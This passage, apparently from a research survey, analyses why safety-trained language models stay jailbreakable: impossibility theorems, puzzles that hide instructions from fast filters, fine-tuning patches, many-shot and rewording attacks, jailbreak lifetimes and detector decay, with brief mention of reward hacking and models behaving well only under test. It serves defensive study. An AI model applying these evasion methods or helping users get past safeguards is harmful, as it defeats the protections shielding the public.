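Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that if training makes a bad behaviour rare but does not remove it, a long enough prompt can bring it out. They treat a language model as a mixture of two sources of text:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P is the probability that the model assigns to a piece of text, and P₋ and P₊ are the probabilities of that text under a badly behaved component and a well-behaved one. The weight α is the bad component's share before the user has typed anything, and safety fine-tuning makes α small.

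A prompt changes the weights. The opening lines of a sonnet make it more likely that the following lines will rhyme, and in the same way text that is typical of the bad component makes it more likely that the model will continue in that manner. Wolf and colleagues assume that the two components remain distinguishable however long the text gets. They measure this with a number β. Each sentence drawn from the bad component multiplies the odds in its favour by roughly e^β or more. The number of sentences that is enough to turn the model is then

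(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

where ε is how far the model's behaviour may still fall short of the bad component's, on a scale from −1 to 1.

Suppose that α is one in a billion, β is 5 and ε is 0.1. The formula gives 4.9 sentences. If the developer makes the bad component a thousand times rarer, so that α is one in a trillion, it gives 6.3. The attacker needs less than a sentence and a half more, because the length grows only with the logarithm of the rarity. Wolf and colleagues also proved that an attacker can overcome a fixed safety instruction at the start of the prompt, but the attacker's text must grow in proportion to the instruction's length.

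The experiments tested traits such as disagreeableness in Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, and a few sentences were enough to shift its behaviour. This supports the mechanism, but being rude is much easier than designing a weapon. If a model does not know how to design one, a prompt that makes it more willing will not give it that knowledge.

The theorem also applies only to the model itself, with its parameters fixed. It does not cover a separate classifier that reads the prompt, and such a classifier may detect several sentences typical of a badly behaved model. An attacker also can't simply follow the proof, because its prompt comes from a component that nobody can extract from a real model, so the experiments used a second model trained to behave badly instead. Wolf and colleagues mention that developers could in theory limit the length of prompts, since better training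 forces the attacker to write longer ones. However, a limit of five or six sentences would make the model useless for most work.

The cryptographic result that Quanta reported is about the filters. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, used time-lock puzzles, a form of encryption that is quick to apply but takes a set amount of computing to undo. To open the standard version, a solver repeatedly squares a number, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by the product of two large primes. The puzzle's maker knows the primes and can take a shortcut, but everyone else has to do the squarings one after another, and extra computers do not speed this up.

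Suppose a filter has a tenth of a second to check each prompt and the model has ten seconds to respond. If someone hides a harmful instruction in a puzzle that takes five seconds to solve, the filter can't uncover the instruction in time, but the model can uncover and follow it. A prompt full of random numbers might look suspicious, so Ball and colleagues also showed that the puzzle can take the form of harmless-looking text. They proved that for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there exist a model and a source of harmful prompts for it such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the two sources apart. The proof assumes that puzzles of this kind, called time-lock puzzles, exist, as most cryptographers believe.

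The theorem shows only that "there exists a model" that a fast filter can fail to protect. Ball and colleagues constructed one that looks for hidden puzzles and solves them, and they acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived. They did not prove that Claude or ChatGPT would do the same. Gluch told Quanta Magazine that the team had asked whether anyone can align language models from the outside without understanding how they work internally. The theorem rules out a fast filter that is guaranteed to protect every possible model, but Quanta's statement that the results should hold for any filter-based system goes further than the theorem.

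The main theorem also leaves developers several options. They could use a filter as powerful as the model, but this would be expensive, and Ball and colleagues object that it would raise the question of how to make the filter itself safe. They could give the filter access to the model's internal workings. Or they could check the model's answers, since instructions for making nerve gas are dangerous however cleverly the user hid the request. Ball and colleagues accept that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. Their separate theorem about output filters concerns harm that is hard to recognise, and their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients.

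A much simpler attack of the same kind has worked on real products. Quanta describes experiments from October 2025 in which Jaiden Fairoze and other researchers got forbidden answers from Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok by writing requests in a code that the models could decode and their filters could not. A better filter can catch that code, but a harder one may still get through as long as the filter has much less computing power than the model.

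*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) contains a theorem that no single set of parameters can make a model follow one mathematical rule exactly on harmful inputs and a different rule exactly on harmless ones. The theorem assumes that the model must do both, and that the functions involved are real-analytic, a strict form of smoothness. The result follows because two such functions that agree on even a small region agree everywhere connected to it.

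The theorem is much weaker than it sounds because of the word "exactly". The curve 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is smooth in the same sense and never reaches 0 or 1, but it is within a millionth of 0 at x = −14 and within a millionth of 1 at x = 14. Developers would be very happy with a model that behaved correctly to within a millionth, but it would still fail the theorem's test.

No theorem can show that every possible system has a jailbreak, because a model that refuses everything has none. Ball and colleagues exclude this case by requiring the filter to accept harmless prompts with high probability. The theorems support the narrower claim that a capable and useful model is very hard to secure completely with imperfect training and low-compute filters. For any particular commercial model, the best evidence that a jailbreak exists is still that somebody has found one.

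### From existence to advantage

Even if every useful model has a jailbreak, attackers have the advantage only if they can find it with the time and money they are willing to spend and use it before the developer blocks it. The theorems do not establish either condition.

Encryption shows that an attack can exist without being practical to find. An attacker could find a 128-bit key by trying every possibility, but at a trillion guesses a second this would take about ten billion billion years, so nobody thinks that the key's existence gives eavesdroppers the advantage. Nasr and colleagues accept that a defence can be secure in this way, but they distinguish it from one that a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break in a day. This argument therefore helps defenders only if jailbreaks are actually hard to find, which has to be measured. The difficulty does differ between models. With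 no added defence, the median successful search took 13 queries against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 58 against GPT-5 Mini.

*Hardening Agentic Web Populations Through Multi-Criterion Competitive Co-Evolution* proposes a way to measure this effect while both sides keep adapting. Researchers would compare the attack success rate against an undefended model with the rate against a defended one once neither side is still gaining. If attacks succeed 90% of the time without the defence and 30% with it, the defence has lowered the success rate by 60 percentage points. The same comparison would show how much less useful the attacks have made the model for legitimate users, because the developer may have responded by making it refuse more often.

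Attackers searching for a jailbreak on a hosted service risk a ban, unlike researchers in a laboratory test. Suppose that each attempt has a 1% chance of success and each failure has a 5% chance of leading to a ban. Without bans, a patient attacker would almost certainly succeed within a few hundred attempts. With bans, the chance of succeeding before losing the account is about 17%. The attacker can open another account, so bans make the search harder but don't end it.

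The developer can also respond to a successful attack by blocking similar prompts along with the exact one. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (2025) models the contest as a game of many rounds in which the defender commits first and the attacker replies. When the simulated defender found a risky prompt, it also blocked similar ones. Groups of related jailbreaks shrank to isolated points, and the attacker gained less and less from searching nearby. This result applies to attackers who search near their earlier successes, and may not apply to someone who thinks of an entirely new approach.

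The developer's response comes too late, though, if the attacker needed only one answer, such as a working design for a weapon. The existence of a jailbreak is therefore much stronger evidence that attackers have the advantage when a single success could be catastrophic. Even then, the attacker has to find a jailbreak that produces the dangerous answer. A proof that some jailbreak exists does not help the attacker find it, and that jailbreak may not produce anything the attacker wants.

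## Why a patch closes one jailbreak and leaves its relatives open

The more related jailbreaks a patch closes along with the reported one, the more work it makes for attackers. They have to start their search again if it stops every version of a trick, but may need only a few minutes of rewording if it stops just the exact prompt. After OpenAI's patch in late 2023, a few minutes of rewording restored part of the old ChatGPT prompts' success rate.

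### How developers patch a model by fine-tuning

The developer first collects jailbreak prompts that worked from its logs, its red teams and public forums. Staff or another language model may write variations on them. The developer pairs each prompt with the answer the model should have given, usually a refusal. It also adds harmless requests with helpful answers. Some of these requests should resemble jailbreaks, or the model may start refusing anything that looks odd.

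Retraining makes the chosen answers more probable. In its simplest form, the training program looks for parameters that make this quantity as small as possible:

L = −Σ log P(refusal | jailbreak prompt) − λ Σ log P(helpful answer | harmless request)

P is the probability that the model gives the answer after the prompt, and λ sets how much weight the harmless requests get. A jailbreak prompt adds 4.6 to L if the model refuses it 1% of the time, but only 0.01 if the model refuses it 99% of the time, so training concentrates on the prompts that still work.

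The developer then tests the new model on the known attacks and on others that it kept out of the training data. It also checks that the model is still useful by giving it ordinary tasks and additional harmless requests. If the model has become worse at programming or refuses too much, the developer changes the mixture of examples and trains again. Outsiders know this outline better than the details because, as Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment*, companies tend not to release their full safety pipelines.

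The formula does not specify what the model should learn from the examples. Suppose that every jailbreak in the training data asks the model to play a character called Rex who obeys no rules. A model that refuses whenever it reads the name Rex fits these examples perfectly, and so does a model that refuses harmful requests whatever character it is asked to play. An attacker can defeat the first model by renaming the character. Adding harmless stories about Rex to the training data would penalise refusing on the name alone, though the model might still learn some other shortcut.

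ChatGPT has refused to do simple sums placed inside old jailbreak prompts, which suggests that the model reacts to the prompts' wording, although a separate filter may be responsible. An essay on ICLR Blogposts, a site for commentary on machine learning research, treats the narrowness of patches as already well known. It advises researchers not to bother showing that a small change to an old attack defeats an updated model, since "patches do not fix the underlying vulnerabilities".

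### Why trained refusals generalise poorly

Most later explanations start from *Jailbroken* (2023), by Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt. They proposed two reasons safety training fails, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

Competing objectives arise because developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones. In a prefix injection, the attacker tells the model to begin its answer by agreeing enthusiastically. That instruction looks harmless, and training has penalised the model for refusing harmless instructions, so it complies. After that opening, a refusal is unlikely. Other attackers forbid the usual phrases of refusal or claim that the request is for research. A patch can train the model to resist one of these tactics, but the developer cannot remove the general willingness to follow instructions, because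 customers pay for it.

Mismatched generalisation occurs when pretraining covers more kinds of text than safety training does. A model may learn to read rare languages, codes and odd spellings from the enormous variety of text in pretraining, but safety training uses far fewer examples, mostly in more ordinary forms. The model may therefore understand a harmful request written in a form it never learned to refuse. Later models that can read more kinds of disguised text may have more of these gaps unless their safety training expands too.

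Xiangyu Qi and colleagues argued in 2024 that safety training mainly changes the first few words of an answer. A model that opens with an apology will usually go on to refuse, but if something gets it past the opening, the rest of the answer may be much as it would have been without safety training. This would explain why prefilling works so well for attackers. It also suggests why adding more ordinary refusals to the training data may achieve little, since they again teach the model how to begin. A developer could include answers that start to comply and then break off, so that the model also learns to refuse partway through.

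*From Models to Services*, a survey from November 2026, still attributes the success of jailbreaks to the two causes proposed in 2023. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) presents compound attacks, which combine tricks that a model resists individually, as evidence for mismatched generalisation. Training may have covered each trick but not the combination.

Other researchers have found ways past safety training that need no elaborate disguise. *Say It Differently* (2025) tested eleven writing styles and found that changing the style alone made jailbreaks significantly more successful, and that size did not sufficiently protect larger models. In *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?* (2024), automatically generated prompts that were not meant to deceive the model also got past its refusals. *Do Methods to Jailbreak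 and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) noted that researchers had tested most attacks and defences only in English, and found that results varied considerably between languages.

These studies show gaps in existing safety training, but a model can have such gaps and still respond well to a patch. Long, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested patching more directly in *When Safety Alignment Fails to Generalize*, using language games, which are rules that change how a sentence looks while leaving its meaning recoverable. They found that training a model on one version of a rule did not protect it against the next, even when the change was minimal. This held for both open-source and closed-source models.

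### Many-shot jailbreaks and a simple power law

A patch can also make stronger versions of an attack less effective without stopping them. Anthropic reported in 2024 that fine-tuning against many-shot jailbreaks, which fill a long prompt with invented examples of an AI complying with harmful requests, raised the number of examples an attacker needed but did not change how the success rate grew as the attacker added more.

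Success here followed a power law, in which multiplying the number of examples by a fixed factor always has the same proportional effect. The success rate itself cannot follow such a law for long, because it cannot exceed 100%. The law applies instead to the negative logarithm of the probability p that the model gives the harmful answer:

−ln p = C × n⁻ᵃ

Here n is the number of examples, C measures the model's initial resistance, and a measures how quickly that resistance falls as examples are added. Training can help by raising C or by lowering a. The table uses invented values to show how many examples an attacker would then need.

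| Chance of a harmful answer | Before training (C = 4, a = 0.5) | After raising C to 8 | After lowering a to 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37% | 16 | 64 | 256 |
| 61% | 64 | 256 | 4,096 |
| 78% | 256 | 1,024 | 65,536 |

Doubling *C* multiplies the number of examples the attacker needs by four in every row, and halving *a* squares the original number. Anthropic's training raised *C*, so an attacker with enough room in the input could make up for the patch by pasting in more examples, which a program can write.

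A limit on input length makes the patch more useful. With room for 500 examples, the attacker's chance of success is about 84% before training. The patch, which raises C, reduces it only to 70%, while the lower a would reduce it to 43%.

Later work on a different attack gives a reason to be cautious about extrapolating such curves. In best-of-N jailbreaking, the attacker sends many randomly altered copies of one request and keeps any harmful answer. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) found that success against medium-sized open-weight models did not follow a fixed power law, contrary to most earlier papers. Part of the apparent change in the curve came from testing only 400 harmful prompts, so the hardest few determined its shape after many attempts. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's result, but a curve that fits well up to 1,000 examples may be wrong at 100,000.

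### The comparison with software security

In *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues (2025) argued that developers of language models are repeating an old mistake from software security. They describe safety fine-tuning as a series of bandages, each covering one method of attack while similar methods still work. They predicted that attackers would keep winning until developers adopted more principled defences and designed models for security from the start.

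Their closest parallel is with memory corruption. Programs in languages such as C can write past the end of the space reserved for a piece of data, which can let an attacker overwrite neighbouring values and sometimes take control of the program. Decades of defensive work have not ended these attacks, and memory errors still account for about 70% of reported software vulnerabilities each year. Languages such as Rust prevent nearly all of these errors because their compilers reject code that breaks the rules for using memory, unless the programmer marks it as unsafe.

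Language models have a similar weakness because they receive the developer's instructions and the user's text as one stream. Williams-King and colleagues say that a phrase telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions worked on OpenAI's leading models for 22 months, until July 2024. Their sources are a news report and an encyclopedia of internet memes, so the exact duration is uncertain.

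The comparison with Rust fits prompt injection better than jailbreaks, because separating instructions from data does not help when the user's own request is the attack. Rust's designers could also state exactly which memory operations to forbid, but harm has no equally exact definition.

Internet routing is another system whose designers left out security, which engineers tried to add later. Networks tell one another which addresses they can reach, and the original system does not check these announcements, so a network can attract another's traffic by mistake or on purpose. Safety fine-tuning is also a late addition, and it covers far fewer inputs than a model can act on. When Williams-King and colleagues asked GPT-4o about breaking into a car, it refused in English and in Japanese but answered when the request involved both languages. They suggest that its safety training had examples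 in each language but none that combined the two. Their example of a smaller model answering an encoded question is weaker, because the answer was close to nonsense and would have taught an attacker nothing.

The internet is also a counterexample to Williams-King and colleagues' argument. Its routing remains insecure, yet people bank online because engineers added encryption on top to protect the messages. Williams-King and colleagues accept that a secure layer can sometimes make up for an insecure foundation. Classifiers around a language model might do the same, even if fine-tuning never makes the model itself secure.

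Their prediction about who will win depends mostly on the resources each side needs. If a new attack takes far fewer resources than a new defence, the defender falls behind. They compare the search for jailbreaks with the search for zero-day exploits, which are attacks that the defender has never seen before. They had some evidence that attacks on language models took fewer resources, since bloggers were maintaining lists of working jailbreaks. But their claim is about the models of early 2025, and the balance can change. FAR.AI's search in 2026 found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5, so we can no longer safely assume that serious jailbreaks of every leading model are easy to find. The owner of a hosted model can also update it for every user at once, while a software company often has to wait for customers to install a patch.

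The other three parallels concern models that might misbehave without a user's help. One compares false routing announcements with reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developer intended. Another compares malware that behaves well inside a test machine with a model that does so during safety tests. The last is a recommendation to use formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about a system, wherever a failure would be catastrophic. NASA spent about $30 million a year on a program of 400,000 lines and reduced the error rate to 0.01 per thousand lines, or about four errors in all. At the ordinary professional rate of 15 to 50 per thousand, the program would have had 6,000 to 20,000 errors.

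Engineers can make a program nearly perfect if they spend enough, but they need a specification of what it should do. Williams-King and colleagues acknowledge that things like human intentions are hard to formalise. Some of the research they recommend would estimate the probability of harm instead of proving that none can occur. That would be a sensible aim, but in January 2025 it was still a research programme, and developers had to release models in the meantime.

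### When training on some variants protects against the rest

*The Evaluation Game* (Wang, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) studies how far a patch's protection extends, using a game between an evaluator who looks for jailbreaks and a trainer who sees each attempt and retrains the model before the next round. Both players make new prompts by transforming ones they already have, for instance by paraphrasing them. In the game, each prompt in the training data protects the model against every prompt within a distance ε, called the generalisation range. The evaluator does well as long as most new prompts are farther than ε from every training prompt.

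Wang and colleagues solve the simplest case, in which prompts are points on a circle of circumference 1. The evaluator has p evenly spaced prompts and tries them in order. The trainer can shift any prompt it has seen by multiples of 1/q of the circle and train on the result. If p is 5 and q is 3, the evaluator's prompts lie at 0, 1/5, 2/5, 3/5 and 4/5. After seeing the prompt at 0, the trainer can also train on the point at 1/3, which is 1/15 away from the evaluator's prompt at 2/5. If ε is greater than 1/15, this protects the model against a prompt the evaluator has not tried. If ε is smaller, the trainer's variations protect against none of the evaluator's other prompts, so it must see all five.

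In general the threshold is gcd(p, q)/(pq), where gcd is the greatest common divisor, so the outcome is very sensitive to whether the trainer's variations match the evaluator's. Suppose the evaluator has 100 prompts (p = 100) and ε is tiny. If q is also 100, a trainer that makes every possible variation of each prompt can protect against all 100 after seeing one, while a trainer that adds only one variation per round needs 50 rounds. If q is 99, the trainer needs all 100 rounds, however many variations it makes. But once ε is larger than 1/198 of the circle, one round is again enough for a trainer that makes every variation.

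Real attackers can invent new transformations and don't have to try prompts in a fixed order, so these numbers can't be used to predict anything about a commercial model. But the results do show two ways a developer can close a whole family of jailbreaks. It can learn how attackers generate variants and generate the same ones itself, or it can find training methods that generalise further.

To see whether protection declines with distance, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned three small open-weight models on 47 jailbreak prompts, repeating the prompts until each model had seen 1,600 examples. They tested each model on 2,999 other jailbreak prompts, collected ten answers to each, and had another language model judge which answers were refusals. They measured the distance between two prompts by comparing the model's internal numerical representations of them. The last two columns of the table give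 refusal rates from a curve fitted to the results, using the measure of distance that showed the strongest effect.

| Model | Average before | Average after | Nearest prompts after | Furthest prompts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30% | 81% | 100% | 22% |
| Mistral 7B | 12% | 86% | 96% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29% | 74% | 87% | 26% |

The averages are good evidence against the most pessimistic view of patching. The 47 prompts covered at least eight subjects, from hacking to hate speech, and training on them taught the models to refuse many jailbreaks they had not seen. Each model's score on a general knowledge test changed by no more than two percentage points, and no model refused more than one of 30 harmless requests. But 30 requests are too few to detect a modest rise in false refusals. They were also plainly worded, so they do not show whether the models would refuse a harmless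 request that resembled a jailbreak.

The averages also overstate the protection, because about 87% of the test prompts came from groups that the researchers chose to be fairly close to the training prompts. Llama and Qwen refused only about a quarter of attempts that used distant prompts. Llama's refusal rate fell less steeply, from 89% to 49%, under another common measure of distance, so the size of the decline depends on the measure used. The distant prompts may also have been harder for other reasons. Still, refusals declined with distance in all three models, as one would expect if a patch protects mainly against close relatives of the jailbreaks in its training data.

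Wang and colleagues conclude that evaluators cannot use a fixed set of test prompts to tell a real repair from a memorised one if the trainer has seen the prompts. Evaluators have to keep some variants secret or make new ones after the patch.

### Choosing which attacks to train on

If a patch protects against only a limited range of attacks, developers need to choose its training examples carefully. Zhou and colleagues found that an attack's success rate was a poor guide to how useful its examples were for defence. For each of ten kinds of attack, they measured how much safer Llama 3 8B became when its defence used examples of only that kind. The ranking by safety gain had a correlation of only 0.215 with the ranking by attack success rate, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

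Automatically optimised strings of characters succeeded most often against the undefended model, at 62%, but ranked seventh in usefulness as defensive examples. Role-play ranked second, although it never succeeded against the undefended model. Perhaps role-play examples resemble many other attacks, while the optimised strings resemble few. The differences in usefulness were small, though, with the best kind of attack scoring 0.904 out of 1 and the optimised strings 0.846. The test also put the examples of refusals in the model's prompt instead of retraining it, so the ranking might differ for a patch made by fine-tuning.

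Zhou and colleagues also show why a developer should not just pick the attacks that are most useful individually. They use the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages how much each attack adds across every order in which the developer could add the attacks. In an invented example, training on attack A alone raises a safety score from 0 to 60, training on B alone raises it to 50, and training on both raises it to 65. A adds 60 if it comes first and 15 if it comes after B, so its Shapley value is 37.5. B's is 27.5. If training on attack C alone raises the score to only 20, but training on A and C together raises it to 80, the developer should choose C over B to go with A, because B mostly repeats what A already covers.

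Ten kinds of attack can be combined in 1,024 ways, and testing a combination can mean retraining the model. Zhou and colleagues measured 300 combinations on Qwen2.5 7B, which they did retrain. They trained a small program on 200 of these, and its predictions for the other 100 correlated at about 0.91 with the measured results. A developer could therefore find a good set of attacks without testing every combination.

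The strongest evidence that a few examples can cover many attacks comes from a test on Ministral 3 8B, with the examples placed in the prompt. The score gave 80% of the weight to resisting new jailbreak tests and 20% to answering harmless requests. Without a defence, the model scored 0.196. Examples of four well-chosen kinds of attack raised this to 0.940, so the jailbreak part of the score was at least 0.92 out of 1. Using the four most successful attacks instead gave 0.861. Random sets of four averaged only 0.534, below the 0.618 average for random pairs, so adding more kinds of attack did not reliably help.

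These results are hard to reconcile with Long and colleagues' finding that even a minimal change could defeat a defence. One possible explanation is that a change that looks small to a person can still move a prompt far in the model's internal representation. A slightly different rule for scrambling words may produce text that shares almost nothing with the training examples, whereas two role-play stories about different characters may have a lot in common. If so, patches should work well against attackers who retell a familiar story but badly against those who can keep inventing new codes.

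## How long jailbreaks work before they are closed

Published jailbreak lifetimes range from a few days to most of a year, and much of that variation comes from measuring different things. A patch may stop a jailbreak prompt on the day the developer installs it, while a reworded version keeps working for months. Such a patch stops people who copy the prompt from a forum but may hardly affect those who write their own.

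### Four lifetimes

At least four periods can count as the lifetime of a jailbreak:

- The lifetime of an exact prompt ends when the same text, unaltered, stops getting harmful answers from the current system.
- The lifetime of a technique ends when no variant of it works any longer. Asking the model to play a character without rules is a technique, and DAN 5.0 and DAN 6.0 are two prompts that use it.
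- Circulation lasts for as long as people keep posting a prompt online, whether or not it still works.
- The lifetime of a model version runs from its release until the developer withdraws it.

Suppose someone posts a jailbreak prompt on 1 March and the developer blocks it on 10 March. People keep sharing it until October, and reworded versions work until the following January. The exact prompt worked for nine days and circulated for seven months, and the technique worked for ten months. A report that gives any one of these figures as "the lifetime" may be accurate but misleading.

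A new model version can stop a jailbreak prompt from working even if nobody meant to patch it. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compares how 3,212 prompts performed on twelve models. Only 151 prompts (4.7%) worked at least nine times in ten on every model, and another 215 worked at most one time in ten on every model. The remaining 89% fell between these extremes. Prompts that were reliable on one model carried over more often to models built on the same pretrained model than to models built on a different one. When an old prompt fails on a new version, the developer may have trained against it, or the new round of training may have broken it by accident. New training could also accidentally make a version vulnerable to prompts that its predecessor resisted.

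Developers often keep old versions of a model available after releasing a new one. OpenAI still offered API customers the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, after it released the November version, so a jailbreak that failed on the newest version could still work on an older one. Copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded never receive the patch.

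### Survival curves

A survival curve shows what share of a set of jailbreaks still works at each point after discovery. The half-life is the time it takes for that share to fall from 100% to 50%.

The curve is more useful than an average because some jailbreaks will still work when the researchers stop testing. Suppose they follow five jailbreaks. Three stop working after 10, 20 and 40 days. The other two still work when the study ends, one after 100 days and the other, which was found late, after 15. The three that stopped lasted 23 days on average, but this leaves out the jailbreak that lasted longest. Counting the other two at 100 and 15 days raises the average to 37 days, which is still too low because both will keep working for some unknown time.

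Statisticians call the two unfinished cases censored. The usual way to include them, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, is

S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ)

where S(t) is the share still working at time t. The product has one factor for each time, up to t, at which something stopped working. In each factor, dᵢ is the number that stopped at that time, and nᵢ is the number that the researchers were still following just before. In the example, one of five stops at 10 days, which leaves 80%. The fifth jailbreak then drops out of the count at 15 days. At 20 days one of the remaining three stops, and the share falls to 80% × 2/3, or 53%. At 40 days one of the remaining two stops, and the share falls to 27%.

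The half-life is therefore 40 days, however long the fourth jailbreak lasts. If it lasted 1,000 days, the average would be over 200 days.

This method assumes that jailbreaks that drop out of the data are as likely to keep working as those that remain, which can easily be false. JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on jailbreak prompts, stopped updating after May 2023, so a prompt that people shared only there would seem to vanish that month. Infrequent testing also makes it hard to tell when a jailbreak stopped working. If a prompt worked in June and failed in November, it could have stopped working at any point in between.

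### The prompts of 2023

Shen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023, which give a rough measure of how long such prompts circulate. They grouped prompts with similar wording into 131 families. About 91% of the families had fewer than nine members, and these circulated for 42 days on average, compared with 208 days for larger ones. Perhaps people kept sharing the prompts that worked. But some of the difference arises because a family needs time to gain many members.

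The 11 largest jailbreak families lasted between 68 and 280 days from first post to last, with a median of 224 days. Four appeared again in the final month of the collection, so they may well have continued afterwards. A survival curve that treats those four as unfinished gives a half-life of 252 days. This is longer than the uncorrected median, as expected, but 11 families are too few for a precise estimate.

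Five prompts in the collection succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest of them had been online for over 240 days. This doesn't show that the prompt went unpatched for 240 days, because a forum post stays up after its prompt stops working, and other users may copy it without checking. Shen and colleagues noticed that the comments under such posts were often about whether the prompt worked.

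For some customers, though, the strongest prompts may really have worked for about that long. The best prompt succeeded more than 99% of the time on the 1 March and 13 June versions of GPT-3.5. The 6 November version was the first in the test to resist it. If OpenAI left the older versions unchanged, an API customer could have relied on such a prompt for about 250 days.

On the November version, 39 of the 55 prompts tested (70.9%) succeeded less than 10% of the time, and the other 16 did better. Shen and colleagues also tested 129 prompts from the smaller families. The average success rate of these prompts fell from 64.4% in March to 61.4% in June and 16.2% in November, but three still succeeded more than 80% of the time. OpenAI may have concentrated on the popular prompts and missed some obscure ones, but these three are weak evidence for this because a larger sample is also more likely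 to contain a few exceptional prompts.

These results measure how vulnerable each version was, and only indirectly how long the prompts lasted. The researchers picked five prompts from each family, including the earliest and the latest. One family first appeared on 16 August, so none of its prompts existed when OpenAI released the March and June versions. The last version that failed and the first that resisted were 146 days apart, and OpenAI may have developed its defence at any time between them.

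The rewording test distinguishes how long a prompt works from how long its technique works. Typing errors in 1% of the words raised the best success rate on the November version only from 47.7% to 51.7%, but errors in 5% raised it to 77.8% and errors in 10% to 85.7%. With the strongest prompts, the researchers needed fewer than four attempts on average to beat the rate they had measured without rewording. However, the average success rate across all the prompts fell from 38.8% with errors in 5% of the words to 27.9% with errors in 10%, presumably because badly garbled prompts are also harder for the model to follow.

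Most of the exact prompts had therefore failed by November, but the technique still worked for anyone who varied the text. Rewording a prompt can greatly reduce an attacker's costs. If finding a jailbreak costs $5,000 and the developer blocks the exact wording every ten days, an attacker who starts again each time spends $100,000 over 200 days, or $500 a day. If a rewording costs $50 and always works, the same access costs $5,950, or about $30 a day. A developer who cites the lifetime of exact prompts as evidence that attackers face high costs is assuming that attackers cannot reword them.

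Takemoto (2024), in *All in How You Ask for It*, found that automatically generated attacks outlasted hand-written ones across the 2023 updates.

### Fortnightly tests in early 2024

Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024) repeated their tests every two weeks in *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, which gives a more detailed picture than three snapshots in eight months. They collected 17 published attack methods and 160 forbidden questions in 16 categories, from malware to political campaigning. They ran the repeated tests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using the methods that need no access to a model's parameters.

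After 16 February 2024, every attack but one became less successful against GPT-3.5. The hand-written prompts and most of the attacks that disguise a request largely stopped working. Three automated methods, which rewrite their prompts in response to the model's answers, remained fairly effective. Success rates against GPT-4 hardly changed during the tests, apart from small declines for one hand-written prompt and one encoding.

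On the date in February, OpenAI's API switched the general name for GPT-3.5 from the June 2023 version to the January 2024 version. The decline therefore reflects the replacement of one model by another, and is little evidence of whether OpenAI patched either of them while it was running. GPT-4's name pointed to the same version throughout, so its flat line is consistent with OpenAI leaving that version alone.

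Shen and colleagues' results, combined with OpenAI's release dates, give a rare measurement of how long a defence can exist before customers get it. On 6 November 2023, OpenAI released a version of GPT-3.5 that resisted most of the old jailbreak prompts. Software that requested the model by its general name kept receiving the vulnerable June version until 16 February 2024, 102 days later, though customers could have switched sooner by requesting the November version specifically. Developers have good reasons to move customers slowly, since a new version may break software that depends on the old one's behaviour. The delay still counts towards the exploit's lifetime, because the jailbreaks kept working on the default version.

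Chu and colleagues also attacked three successive versions of Meta's Llama, and their results give a rough idea of which techniques still work on a new model. The figures below are success rates on the 160 questions. The two hand-written prompts were among the most popular on JailbreakChat.

| Attack | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written role-play prompt (AIM) | 13% | 0% | 0% |
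| Hand-written "developer mode" prompt | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Automated random search (LAA) | 88% | 88% | 55% |
| Translation into Zulu | 8% | 14% | 21% |
| No attack | 31% | 39% | 39% |

The hand-written prompts stopped working within one generation. The automated search was as effective on Llama 3 as on Llama 2, but weaker on Llama 3.1. It adapts its prompt to each model, so the technique survived but no particular prompt did. Translating the questions into Zulu worked better with each version, perhaps because the newer models understood Zulu better. It still worked less often than asking in plain English, which succeeded so often because some of the 160 questions were fairly innocent. A jailbreak that fails on one model may work on a more capable one.

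### How quickly a detector goes out of date

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, kept an input classifier fixed and measured how soon new jailbreaks got past it. One reason to use a separate classifier is that retraining a leading model is slow and expensive. They think the safety training of models in use is often months or more behind the latest attacks.

Their dataset covers February to December 2023 and contains about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts. The harmless prompts came from real conversations with a chatbot. About 900 of the jailbreaks came from Shen and colleagues' data, after the researchers discarded many entries that were harmless, incomplete or useful for only one request. The other 3,000 are partly simulated. The researchers recovered 188 archived copies of JailbreakChat, which listed 76 suitable prompts with their votes. For each day they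 drew ten prompts to imitate the choices of novices, who mostly picked prompts with many votes, and experienced users, who picked those gaining votes fastest. They then attached a different harmful request to each prompt that lacked one.

A detector trained on the first month of this data and not updated afterward missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first. Nine months later it missed 5.5%, while wrongly blocking about one harmless prompt in 1,000. On a service that received 100,000 jailbreak attempts a month, the number that got past the detector would rise from 200 to 5,500, though the main model might still refuse some of those.

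Retraining every week almost eliminated the decay. Over the whole period, the fixed detector missed 4.2% of jailbreaks, and the retrained one missed 0.3%. The retraining needed no new human labels. Each week the detector classified the latest prompts, and the researchers retrained it on those classifications as if they were all correct. This worked as well as having people label every prompt, because the jailbreaks changed slowly enough for the detector to recognise most new ones and learn from them.

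It worked much less well when the detector started with one week of labelled data instead of a month. The next table gives the share of jailbreaks that this detector missed at a false positive rate of 0.3%.

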